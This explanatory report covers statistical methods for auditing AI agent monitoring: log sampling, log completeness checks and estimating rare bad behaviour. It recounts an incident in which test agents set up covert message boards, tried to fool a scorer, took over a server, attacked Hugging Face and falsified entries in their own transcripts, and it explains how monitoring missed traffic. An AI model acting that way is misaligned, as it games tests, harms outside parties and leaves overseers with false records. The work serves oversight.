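The two methods work well together. An overseer could keep 1 in 1,000 runs by a random draw at the start, then add others at the end by a second draw based on score. A flagged run with a 3% chance in the second draw would have an inclusion probability of 1 − 0.999 × 0.97, or about 3.1%. The first draw gives every run a minimum chance of being kept that doesn't depend on the monitor.

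### Retention under the EU's AI Act

The law may restrict which records an overseer can discard. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes logging duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. An agent that repairs accounting software would probably fall outside that category.

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. The article doesn't mention chains of thought or activations. It lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the result.

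According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override this.

Neither duty applies yet. The original date for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and set 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

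Once the duties apply, a deployer of a high-risk system will probably have to keep all of its automatic logs for at least six months. It can still use sampling to decide which runs people read and which extra records, such as activations, to store. Keeping all the text is affordable, since six months of it from the invented deployment would take at most about 1.2 terabytes if no run were longer than 50,000 tokens.

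## Checking that the record is complete and true

Weighting can correct for runs that an overseer chose not to read, but not for unrecorded runs or false entries. The overseer needs separate checks to find these, and the first is to establish what the record should contain.

### What a coverage figure refers to

A coverage figure means little unless it specifies which runs it covers. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic escaped monitoring. Four months later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on such tests, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The March figure may well have been accurate, because it measured coverage of internal coding agents, not cybersecurity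 tests.

Suppose the company in the invented deployment monitors 999,000 of its 1,000,000 monthly runs and reports 99.9% coverage. It also carries out 50,000 test runs that no monitor reads, so its coverage of all runs is 95.1%, which is still high. But if the test runs contain 1,000 unauthorised actions, as many as the monthly runs contain, the monitors cover only half of the unauthorised actions.

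The software that decides what counts as an agent run can also distort the coverage figure. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the staff member found that the monitoring skipped agents other than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and missed every call to a subagent, an agent that another agent starts. A small configuration change could also make the software misclassify an agent's traffic, so that monitors were much less likely to read it. If a company counts only the runs its software recognises, a misclassified run is missing from both the number of monitored runs and the total, so reported coverage stays at 99.9% while real coverage falls. The total should therefore come from a source that doesn't depend on the monitoring software,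 such as billing records.

Companies state some limits on their claims. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's assessment covers its "most-used internal platform" and that OpenAI reports monitoring "most" deployment settings. Outsiders can't tell from either phrase how much activity is left out.

### The Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to its technical report, an internal research model was mostly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

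The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all had access to a server that supplied software packages, and they found a way to leave messages on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

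The missing monitors were only part of the failure, because OpenAI also allowed testing to continue after two alerts. The first, on 27 June, was about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the same server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The second alert came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made some fixes, and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

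The record contained some of the evidence and people had read it, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that agents were communicating with one another, and a complete record would not have fixed that.

### A first set of transcripts that held about 30%

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August.

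For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like this finds agents that did what the searchers already know about. To learn what it had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. METR reports that a more detailed search by OpenAI later traced six.

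Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since three successes out of 15 are consistent with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. It found 1,196, and the two sets combined contained about 1,300. Going by these totals, the broader search missed about 100 of the original transcripts, so it would not have been enough by itself either.

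The larger set changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, as OpenAI and METR had at one point expected, the published report would have omitted the falsification.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

The investigators drew 100 new random messages and had an AI agent search the full set of transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found an agent that had probably written the message, but not the action, and one remained unexplained. (The accompanying table lists seven in the middle group, so one of its counts must be wrong.)

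Among the partial failures, three messages appeared after their author's transcript had ended, in one case three and a half hours later, so those transcripts had probably been cut short. Another two came from an agent whose container (its isolated computing environment) had been reset. The reset erased part of the transcript and part of the agent's memory, but not the messages. The agent later found them and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

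METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 leaves both figures fairly uncertain. The usual 95% interval for 93 successes out of 100 runs from about 86% to 97%. If the true share were 86%, a sample would contain 93 or more successes only about one time in forty, and if it were 97%, 93 or fewer would be about equally rare. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors gives 88% to 98%, but it works badly for shares near 100% and here sets the lower end too high. An overseer who wanted a margin of 2 points either way would need to trace about 600 messages.

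For the 99 messages with a known or probable author, the lower end of the interval is just under 95%, so the sample alone does not quite support "well over 95%". A separate estimate, based on the timing of container resets, suggested that the resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which fits the tracing results.

These percentages describe one message board. The sample left out files, and counting messages gives more weight to agents that posted more. More seriously, the broader search selected transcripts that mentioned the board, and the investigators then checked those transcripts against messages from the same board. An agent that joined the attack without using the board could be missing from both the transcripts and the messages. METR searched the transcripts for other channels and judged that they carried a small minority of the communication. But most of those transcripts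 came from users of the main board, so the search could easily have missed agents that used only the other channels.

### Reconstructing the times of events

The transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place. Without those times, the investigators could not say which agent had discovered something and which had copied it.

Researchers estimated when an agent took each action by finding moments when it saw the real time, for example in a web server's reply, and spacing the actions in between evenly. To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

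The test was easier than the real task because known times come in clusters, so a hidden time was usually close to a known one. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were at moments when the agent had seen the time, and the estimates for these were right to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and their estimates were right to within a few minutes. This suggests that typical errors are small, but it is weak evidence about rare, large errors. If one estimate in twenty were off by hours, a sample of ten would miss all of these errors about 60% of the time.

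### Entries that are present but false

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents falsified tool calls, so the record did not match what the software had done. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way.

All the falsified entries METR found were small and obvious tests. The search missed some cases the investigators already knew about, so the true share is probably above 7%. They also could not rule out subtler falsification, though they argued that if agents had made ambitious efforts to hide it, there would have been some half-successful attempts, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that agents improve their methods gradually and that failed attempts stay in the record.

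Agents may also have altered the message board. By 19 July they had obtained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted it, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages, but it had no transcripts from those last days. The completeness of the transcripts was judged against the board, so any deletions would have made the transcripts look more complete than they were.

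### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. These agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

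The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

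GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. METR also notes that people could not have covered so much material in the time available.

An AI agent did the tracing, so its errors affect the completeness estimate too. Missed matches make the transcripts look less complete than they are, and false matches have the opposite effect. A person could rule out false matches by checking all 93, which would take only modest work.

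### The investigators' access

METR calls OpenAI very forthcoming and the exercise an excellent precedent, but Charnock and colleagues say limited access and capacity constrained the investigation. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, made nine researchers available for questions, and raised the investigators' text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

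There is good evidence for the less favourable view. The investigators couldn't run the research model that led the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report, but readers can't check this.

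METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this conflict influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, that a company should give a reason for each refusal, and that the evaluator should say whether any redaction matters to the findings. The first two would have helped here. On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader set of data, and OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling it would take too long. OpenAI collected a fuller set only after the tracing exercise had shown how much was missing.

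### Building the checks in beforehand

METR had to improvise its checks after the event. An overseer can prepare similar ones in advance, at much lower cost.

Sequence numbers are the simplest check for missing log entries. If each entry carries the next number in a series, a jump from 41 to 44 shows that two entries are missing. The numbers have to come from software outside the agent's container, or a reset could restart the count and hide the gap. Numbering can't detect entries lost from the end of a run unless a separate system records how many there should be.

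A log can also make later changes to its entries detectable. Each new entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An agent that controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the overseer should regularly copy the latest code to a place the agent can't reach. This shows whether anyone has changed an entry since the software wrote it, but not whether the entry was true. The tool calls in the Hugging Face case were false from the start, and an unbroken chain would have made them seem more credible than they were.

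Catching false entries requires a second record from a different source. During one test of falsification, the transcript contained a command that should have created a file, but no file appeared. A list of files kept by the storage system would have exposed the mismatch. Other organisations can also hold useful records. Hugging Face published the date it cut off the agents' access, and the transcripts matched that date.

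An overseer can test the log directly by inserting harmless actions with a unique marker, called planted or seeded events, into randomly chosen runs and then looking for them in the record. Finding all of them is evidence that the log is complete, but a log that loses 5% of its entries would still pass a test with 50 planted events about one time in 13. Tracing randomly chosen real events, as METR did, avoids the risk that planted events are easier to record than real ones, but it works only for events that also left a trace outside the log.

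### Estimating a total from two records

Two incomplete records can give an estimate of how many events are in neither. Suppose that the main log of the invented deployment contains 900 file deletions and that the storage system, which keeps only some of its records, lists 200. Of these, 180 appear in both. The main log therefore caught 180 of the 200 deletions on the second list, or 90%. If it caught the same share of all deletions, the total is

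900 × 200 / 180 = 1,000

Together the two records contain 920 different deletions, so about 80 are in neither. Sampling error alone gives a margin of about 40 either way on the estimated total of about 1,000. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second.

The estimate depends on the two records missing events independently. Suppose another 500 deletions happened through a route that neither system monitors. The three counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 1,000, although the true total would be 1,500.

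A shared weakness has a similar effect even when it is only partial. In the next invented example, both records often miss very fast deletions.

| Kind of deletion | True number | In the main log | In the second record | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 800 | 180 | 144 |
| Very quick | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 2,000 | 900 | 200 | 146 |

The bottom row gives an estimate of 900 × 200 / 146, or about 1,230, which is far too low. Events that are easy to record are more likely to be in both lists, so the overlap is too large. An overseer who can tell the two kinds of event apart should make a separate estimate for each, which gives the correct total here. However, the estimate for very quick deletions depends on only two matches and would double with one match fewer.

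Some errors raise the estimate instead. If inaccurate clocks kept the overseer from matching 30 of the original 180 shared deletions, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,200. A backup that switches on only when the main log fails would share almost no events with it, so the estimate would be far too high. Shared blind spots are more dangerous for an overseer because they make the record look more complete than it is.

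OpenAI has published a comparison with this weakness. It reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research institute GovAI, points out that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases, which a monitor is also most likely to catch. Treating the two sets of flags as two lists would then suggest that the monitor misses nothing, even if it misses less obvious cases.

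### What companies should report

Most of GovAI's recommendations concern offline monitoring, in which monitors and then people review what an agent has already done. It wants companies to report the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment. Such reports would have drawn attention to a category such as cybersecurity tests, where OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running.

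GovAI also asks for the share of planted attacks that reach human reviewers and the share of those that the reviewers escalate. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. An invented test with 200 planted attacks illustrates how much this filtering can matter.

| Stage | Attacks remaining | Share of the previous stage |
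|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | |
| A monitor reads the transcript | 180 | 90% |
| The monitor flags it | 144 | 80% |
| It passes the filters and reaches a person | 108 | 75% |
| The person escalates it | 90 | 83% |

A company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 80% of the attacks it reads, yet the whole system catches 45%.

The later stages of review matter because people read very few of the transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that the company's main internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people read about 50. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps, and Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of human reviewers at any company. The researchers propose planting flaws across all agent activity and reporting the share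 that gets past both monitors and people.

Other industries already plant test cases. The agency that screens American air passengers projects fictitious weapons onto its officers' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't. Such tests probably make the system look better than it is, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. GovAI adds that planted attacks are informative only if they resemble what a misaligned agent would do, and nobody has a good collection of real attacks to compare them with.

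Finally, GovAI proposes reporting the time between an attack and its detection. Pistillo and colleagues would also count the time until someone reviews the flag and until someone fixes the problem. Reporting only the detection time would have left out most of the delay in a September 2026 incident at OpenAI. The monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

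The time it takes to fix a problem also shows when reviewers are overloaded. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish. A company would presumably bring in more staff in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

Delay figures also need a stated denominator. An attack that nobody detects has no detection time, so an average over detected attacks leaves out the worst cases. In the invented test, the company might report a median delay of 20 minutes for the 90 attacks that reviewers escalated. The median for all 200 attacks is undefined, because more than half of them (110) were never escalated.

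## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Even with a complete and accurate record, the overseer has to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, because people read only a few thousand runs a month. Every other run has at most a monitor's verdict, which may be wrong. To estimate how many runs in the invented deployment included an unauthorised action (bad runs), the overseer has to combine the verdicts with the human reviews and allow for runs whose records are missing.

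### Reviewing only flagged runs

The monitor in the sampling example flags 10,000 of the million runs, including 800 of the 1,000 bad runs. If reviewers read all the flagged runs and no others, the overseer's count of bad runs is 200 too low.

The reviews also give misleading estimates of the monitor's accuracy. Every known bad run has a flag, so the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is 80%. Every run that reviewers have confirmed as clean also has a flag, so the false positive rate appears to be 100% when it is 0.92% (9,200 of the 999,000 clean runs). The sensitivity error is easier to miss because a false positive rate of 100% is obviously wrong, while a sensitivity of 100% looks like good performance.

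Statisticians call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 for medical tests, where doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients who screened positive. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that the same problem arises when a language model's confidence determines which of its answers people check.

Reviewers can estimate how many bad runs a monitor misses by checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged runs. Suppose a deployment has about 10,000 flagged runs and 1 million unflagged ones. If 8% of the reviewed flagged runs and 0.02% of the reviewed unflagged runs are bad, the deployment contains about 800 flagged and 200 unflagged bad runs. The monitor's sensitivity, the share of bad runs it flags, is then about 800/1,000, or 80%. This works only if reviewers choose runs at random within each group.

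The unflagged sample also has to be large. The best split for counting assigns 1,677 reviews to unflagged runs. In about 71% of months, those reviews find no bad runs, so the sensitivity again appears to be 100%. When n random reviews find no bad runs, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.18%, or about 1,770 missed runs, so the sensitivity could be as low as 31%. The overseer should report that lower limit along with the 100%.

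### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sometimes an overseer knows how many runs the monitor flagged but can't read any of them, perhaps because a customer's contract forbids it. If the overseer knows the monitor's error rates from earlier tests, it can work backwards from the flag rate. Let θ be the true share of bad runs, s the sensitivity, α the false positive rate and q the share of runs with a flag. Flags come from the bad runs that the monitor catches and the clean runs that it wrongly flags:

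q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Subtracting α from both sides gives q − α = (s − α)θ, so

θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. In the invented deployment, q is 1%, s is 80% and α is 0.92%, so the corrected estimate is (1 − 0.92)/(80 − 0.92), or about 0.1%. The table shows how the estimate changes when the overseer has one of the error rates wrong.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Estimated share of bad runs |
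|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 0.92% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 70% | 0.92% | 0.12% |
| 90% | 0.92% | 0.09% |
| 80% | 0.80% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 80% | 1.10% | −0.13% |

An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity barely changes the estimate. But underestimating the false positive rate by 0.12 percentage points more than doubles the estimate, and overestimating it by slightly more than that makes the estimate negative.

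### Why false positives dominate

When 0.1% of runs are bad, a small error in the assumed false positive rate moves the estimate about 999 times as far as the same error in the sensitivity, because there are 999 clean runs for every bad one. If θ is the share of runs that are bad, s is the sensitivity and α is the false positive rate, a small error e in α moves the estimate by about e(1 − θ)/(s − α), and the same error in s moves it by about eθ/(s − α). The ratio of the first to the second is (1 − θ)/θ. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for a more elaborate estimator.

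The same imbalance affects an overseer who uses the flag rate without any correction. Dobi and colleagues write its relative error as

α/θ − (1 − s + α)

The first term has no upper limit, while the second, which comes mostly from missed cases, can't exceed 1 because a monitor can miss at most all of them. The invented monitor's flag rate overstates the share of runs that are bad whenever that share is below 4.4%.

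A change in the false positive rate can therefore look like a change in the agent. If customers started using the agent for a new kind of task, and this raised the false positive rate from 0.92% to 1.00%, an overseer who still corrected with the old rate would report that bad runs had doubled. Dobi and colleagues, who measure harmful content at Pinterest, don't trust a sudden rise until they have relabelled the same items and had experts check those that most affect the estimate.

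They also argue that the error rates should come from a random part of the same sample as the estimate. A test set chosen for convenience may contain easier or harder cases than that sample. For example, a test set of short, simple runs would probably make the invented monitor's false positive rate look too low, which would make the corrected estimate too high.

Measuring a false positive rate precisely requires many reviews. To reduce the standard error of the corrected total to 200 bad runs, reviewers would have to label about 364,000 clean runs, even if the overseer already knew the sensitivity exactly. They could achieve the same precision without the monitor by reviewing a uniform sample of about 25,000 runs from the deployment. An overseer who can read the runs should therefore use the reviews differently.

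Human reviewers have false positives too. If they wrongly judged one clean run in 1,000 to be bad, a uniform review would put the rate at about 0.2% instead of 0.1%. In tests by Dobi and colleagues, a single reviewer's false positive rate was at least 1.9% in one policy area and 1.3% in another, since a majority vote of three reviewers lowered it by that many percentage points. With the best split for counting, each unflagged run that a reviewer judges to be bad adds 590 to the estimate. There will rarely be more than one or two of these a month, so the overseer can easily have a second and third person read them.

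### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, starts from machine labels for every run and uses a random set of human labels to correct them:

estimated share = average machine label over all runs + average of (human label − machine label) over the reviewed runs

Suppose the overseer treats each flag as a machine label of 1 and has people review a uniform sample of 2,000 runs. The machine labels total 10,000 bad runs. The reviewers find 18 false flags and no missed cases. Each reviewed run represents 500 runs, so the correction subtracts 9,000 from the total, leaving an estimate of 1,000 bad runs. This is Zrnic and Candès's estimator from the section on sampling, with the same inclusion probability for every run.

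The method's estimate is right on average no matter how bad the monitor is, but it can be imprecise. The number of false flags varies by about four from one sample to the next, and each false flag shifts the estimate by 500. The standard error is about 2,160, three times what it would be if the overseer ignored the monitor.

A later version of the method avoids this by giving the machine labels less weight when they are less useful. Here the overseer could get the same result by replacing the labels with calibrated probabilities, 8% for a flagged run and 0.02% for an unflagged one. According to Shen and colleagues, the best possible reduction in variance from a large set of machine labels is ρ², the squared correlation between the human and machine labels:

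ρ² = (s − α)² θ(1 − θ) / [q(1 − q)]

For the hypothetical monitor this is 6.3%, because most of its flags are wrong. The next table compares ways of using 2,000 reviews on the same deployment, where the true total is 1,000.

| Use of the 2,000 reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Measure the false positive rate, then apply Rogan–Gladen (sensitivity already known) | 2,700 |
| Prediction-powered inference with each flag counted as a bad run | 2,160 |
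| Uniform review, ignoring the monitor | 707 |
| Prediction-powered inference with calibrated probabilities | 684 |
| Best split between flagged and unflagged runs | 375 |

For rare behaviour, the monitor is much more useful for choosing which runs people read than for adjusting the results of a uniform review. This would be less true if the monitor had far fewer false positives: if the false positive rate α fell to 0.01%, ρ² would be about 71%.

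### Doubly robust estimation

An overseer that chooses which runs to review knows each run's inclusion probability, but when transcripts are lost to failed uploads, it has to estimate the probability that each one survived. Doubly robust estimation handles this case with the same formula as before. Each run contributes f, its predicted probability of being bad. Each surviving run also contributes a correction, (y − f)/p, where y is 1 for a bad run and 0 for a clean one, and p is the run's estimated probability of survival.

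If m is the run's true probability of being bad and π its true probability of survival, its expected contribution is f + (π/p)(m − f). The error is therefore

(m − f)(π/p − 1)

The error is zero if either the prediction or the survival probability is right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, the error is the product of two small numbers.

In the failed-upload example, half of the 200,000 long runs lost their transcripts, and the surviving half contained 300 of the 600 bad ones. Suppose the overseer has two crude models. One puts the survival probability at 60% instead of 50%, and the other predicts that 0.25% of long runs are bad instead of 0.3%. Weighting alone gives 300/0.6, or 500 bad runs, and the predictions alone also give 500. The doubly robust estimate is 500 + (300 − 250)/0.6, or about 583.

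The method's name may inspire too much confidence, though. Both models must learn about the lost runs from recorded information, so the method assumes that the transcripts are missing at random. If agents delete the transcripts of bad runs, the surviving runs will bias both models.

### Checking the estimate while reviews arrive

An overseer will usually want to check the estimate during the month and stop reviewing once the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable when used this way. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the overseer calculates it once, at a time fixed in advance. If the overseer calculates one after every tenth of the reviews, the chance that at least one of the ten misses is about 19%, and it keeps growing with more checks.

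A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however often the overseer looks. One way to build it is to imagine, for each possible rate, a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that rate. The bets are fair if the rate is correct, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The overseer can therefore rule out any rate against which the gambler has reached 20.

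If reviewers read a uniform sample, one fair bet against a rate of 0.1% multiplies the gambler's money by 4.996 when a run is bad and by 0.996 when it is clean. The bet is fair because, at that rate, the expected multiplier is 0.001 × 4.996 + 0.999 × 0.996 = 1. If five of the first 1,000 runs are bad, a gambler who started with one unit has about 58, and the overseer can rule out 0.1%. With only one bad run, the gambler has about 0.09 units, and 0.1% remains possible. The full method places such bets against every possible rate and adjusts their size using earlier results.

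*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of betting with the doubly robust formula. Its method collects AI judges' scores for each item, then randomly decides whether to request a human label, with a higher probability where earlier human labels were hard to predict. In a simulation with three AI judges and 10,000 items, the method needed 620 human labels on average to produce an interval 10 points wide. The best of the other methods needed 734, and prediction-powered inference with uniform sampling needed 880. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, it needed about 870 labels, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative.

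A confidence sequence gives wider intervals because it lets people check the results at any time. With the simulated 10,000 items and human labels for about a fifth of them, its interval was 5.4 points wide on average, compared with 3.4 points for an ordinary interval calculated once at the end. Narrowing it to the same width would take roughly two and a half times as many labels.

Gao and colleagues also tested other rules for choosing which items people label. Choosing the items on which the AI judges disagreed most did much worse than choosing at random, although it seems like an obvious policy. Judges can disagree about an item that people find easy, and they can all agree on a wrong answer.

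The simulated rate was 50%, so the label counts don't apply to behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs. Gao and colleagues also assume that all items come from one unchanging population, so if the developer updates the agent mid-month, the overseer should start a new sequence.

### Tests with AI judges

The number of human labels an AI judge saves depends on the judge and the method. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares two ways of estimating how often a model answers exam questions correctly. People can check a random sample of the model's answers, or measure an AI judge's error rates and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the judge's verdicts on all the answers.

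Eight models judged one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs on each of two multiple-choice tests. Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where checking the answers directly took 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 gets about 81% of the questions right, so a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly every answer, even if it is poor at spotting the wrong ones.

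Even these figures overstate the judges' usefulness in some ways, because the comparison assumes that machine verdicts are free and unlimited and that people can obtain as many correct and incorrect answers as they want to test the judge on. When the researchers included the price of running the judges, using one was cheaper only if a human label cost more than an amount that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the six pairs.

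In another way, the comparison is too harsh on AI judges, because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, although a random sample of labels is also direct evidence about the rate. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels for both purposes, and with well-chosen weights and enough labels it should do no worse than the human labels alone. The test is therefore better evidence against Rogan–Gladen than against AI judges in general. However, it is particularly relevant to rare behaviour. By the same formula, the invented monitor would need about 15 times as many labels as direct checking.

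Shen and colleagues try to get more out of a small number of human labels by restricting the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate to plausible ranges. They calculate the two ranges from those labels, then find the failure rate and the values within the ranges that together best fit all the human and machine labels.

In tests on toxic comments from the Jigsaw dataset and unsafe chatbot answers from SafeRLHF, the method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence and made a separate estimate for each group reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and more than 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest reductions when there were few labels.

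These gains come with some bias. If a range excludes the judge's true error rate, the estimate will be off by an amount that doesn't shrink with more labels. Shen and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, where the range is a single value, and conclude that the unconstrained method is more accurate once there are enough labels. In the invented deployment, fixing the false positive rate 0.1 points too low or too high would move the estimate by about 0.12 points, which is more than the behaviour's true rate. The method looks promising for estimating common failures, but it could mislead an overseer of rare ones.

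### Judges that repeat their mistakes

One way to reduce false positives is to have the monitor check each run several times and count only the runs it flags every time. This works well if the monitor's mistakes are independent. With two independent readings, the hypothetical monitor would flag only 0.0085% of clean runs both times, or about 85 a month.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether repeated judgments are independent. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, with some randomness in its word choice, which produced 52,500 judgments across all models.

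Repeated judgments of the same answer by the same model were far from independent. On the part of the test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation r between two such judgments, among answers of the same kind, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect, as for steps from the same run, shows that ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Adding more judgments hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r. In the least correlated case, going from 10 to 20 judgments would raise it only from 1.81 to 1.89.

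If two readings by the hypothetical monitor had a correlation of 0.8, 0.74% of clean runs would get flags from both, or about 7,400 false alarms a month. An overseer who assumed the readings were independent would expect 85.

Zhang and Martinez then showed how the assumption affects an estimate made without human labels. A common statistical model estimates a judge's error rates from how often the judge's repeated answers agree. When a judge gives the same wrong answer ten times, the statistical model treats the agreement as a sign of accuracy. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test, its 95% intervals for the false positive rate missed the true value, and it underestimated the total error rate.

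Adding a single parameter for the correlation to the model helped a lot. About 90% of the intervals for the false positive rate then contained the true value on the balanced part of the test, but only 57% did on the harder part. Most of the failures on the harder part came from cases where the judge had no reference answer and was at least as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. Repetition cannot reveal this, because the pattern of answers would look the same if the labels "right" and "wrong" were swapped.

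In the cases where the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, human labels for five to seven answers reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 points to 3. The researchers chose those answers so that the mix of right and wrong matched the full set, which an overseer couldn't do, so the benefit in practice would be smaller. The labels also didn't help the model decide which of the other answers were correct.

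Zhang and Martinez recommend prediction-powered inference when an overseer has a random sample of human labels and only wants to know a rate, because it requires fewer assumptions. They suggest using their own model when the overseer also needs a probability for each item. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlation between their simulated judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, or made all the judges fail together on 8% of the items, the prediction-powered intervals remained valid because the correction came from the human labels.

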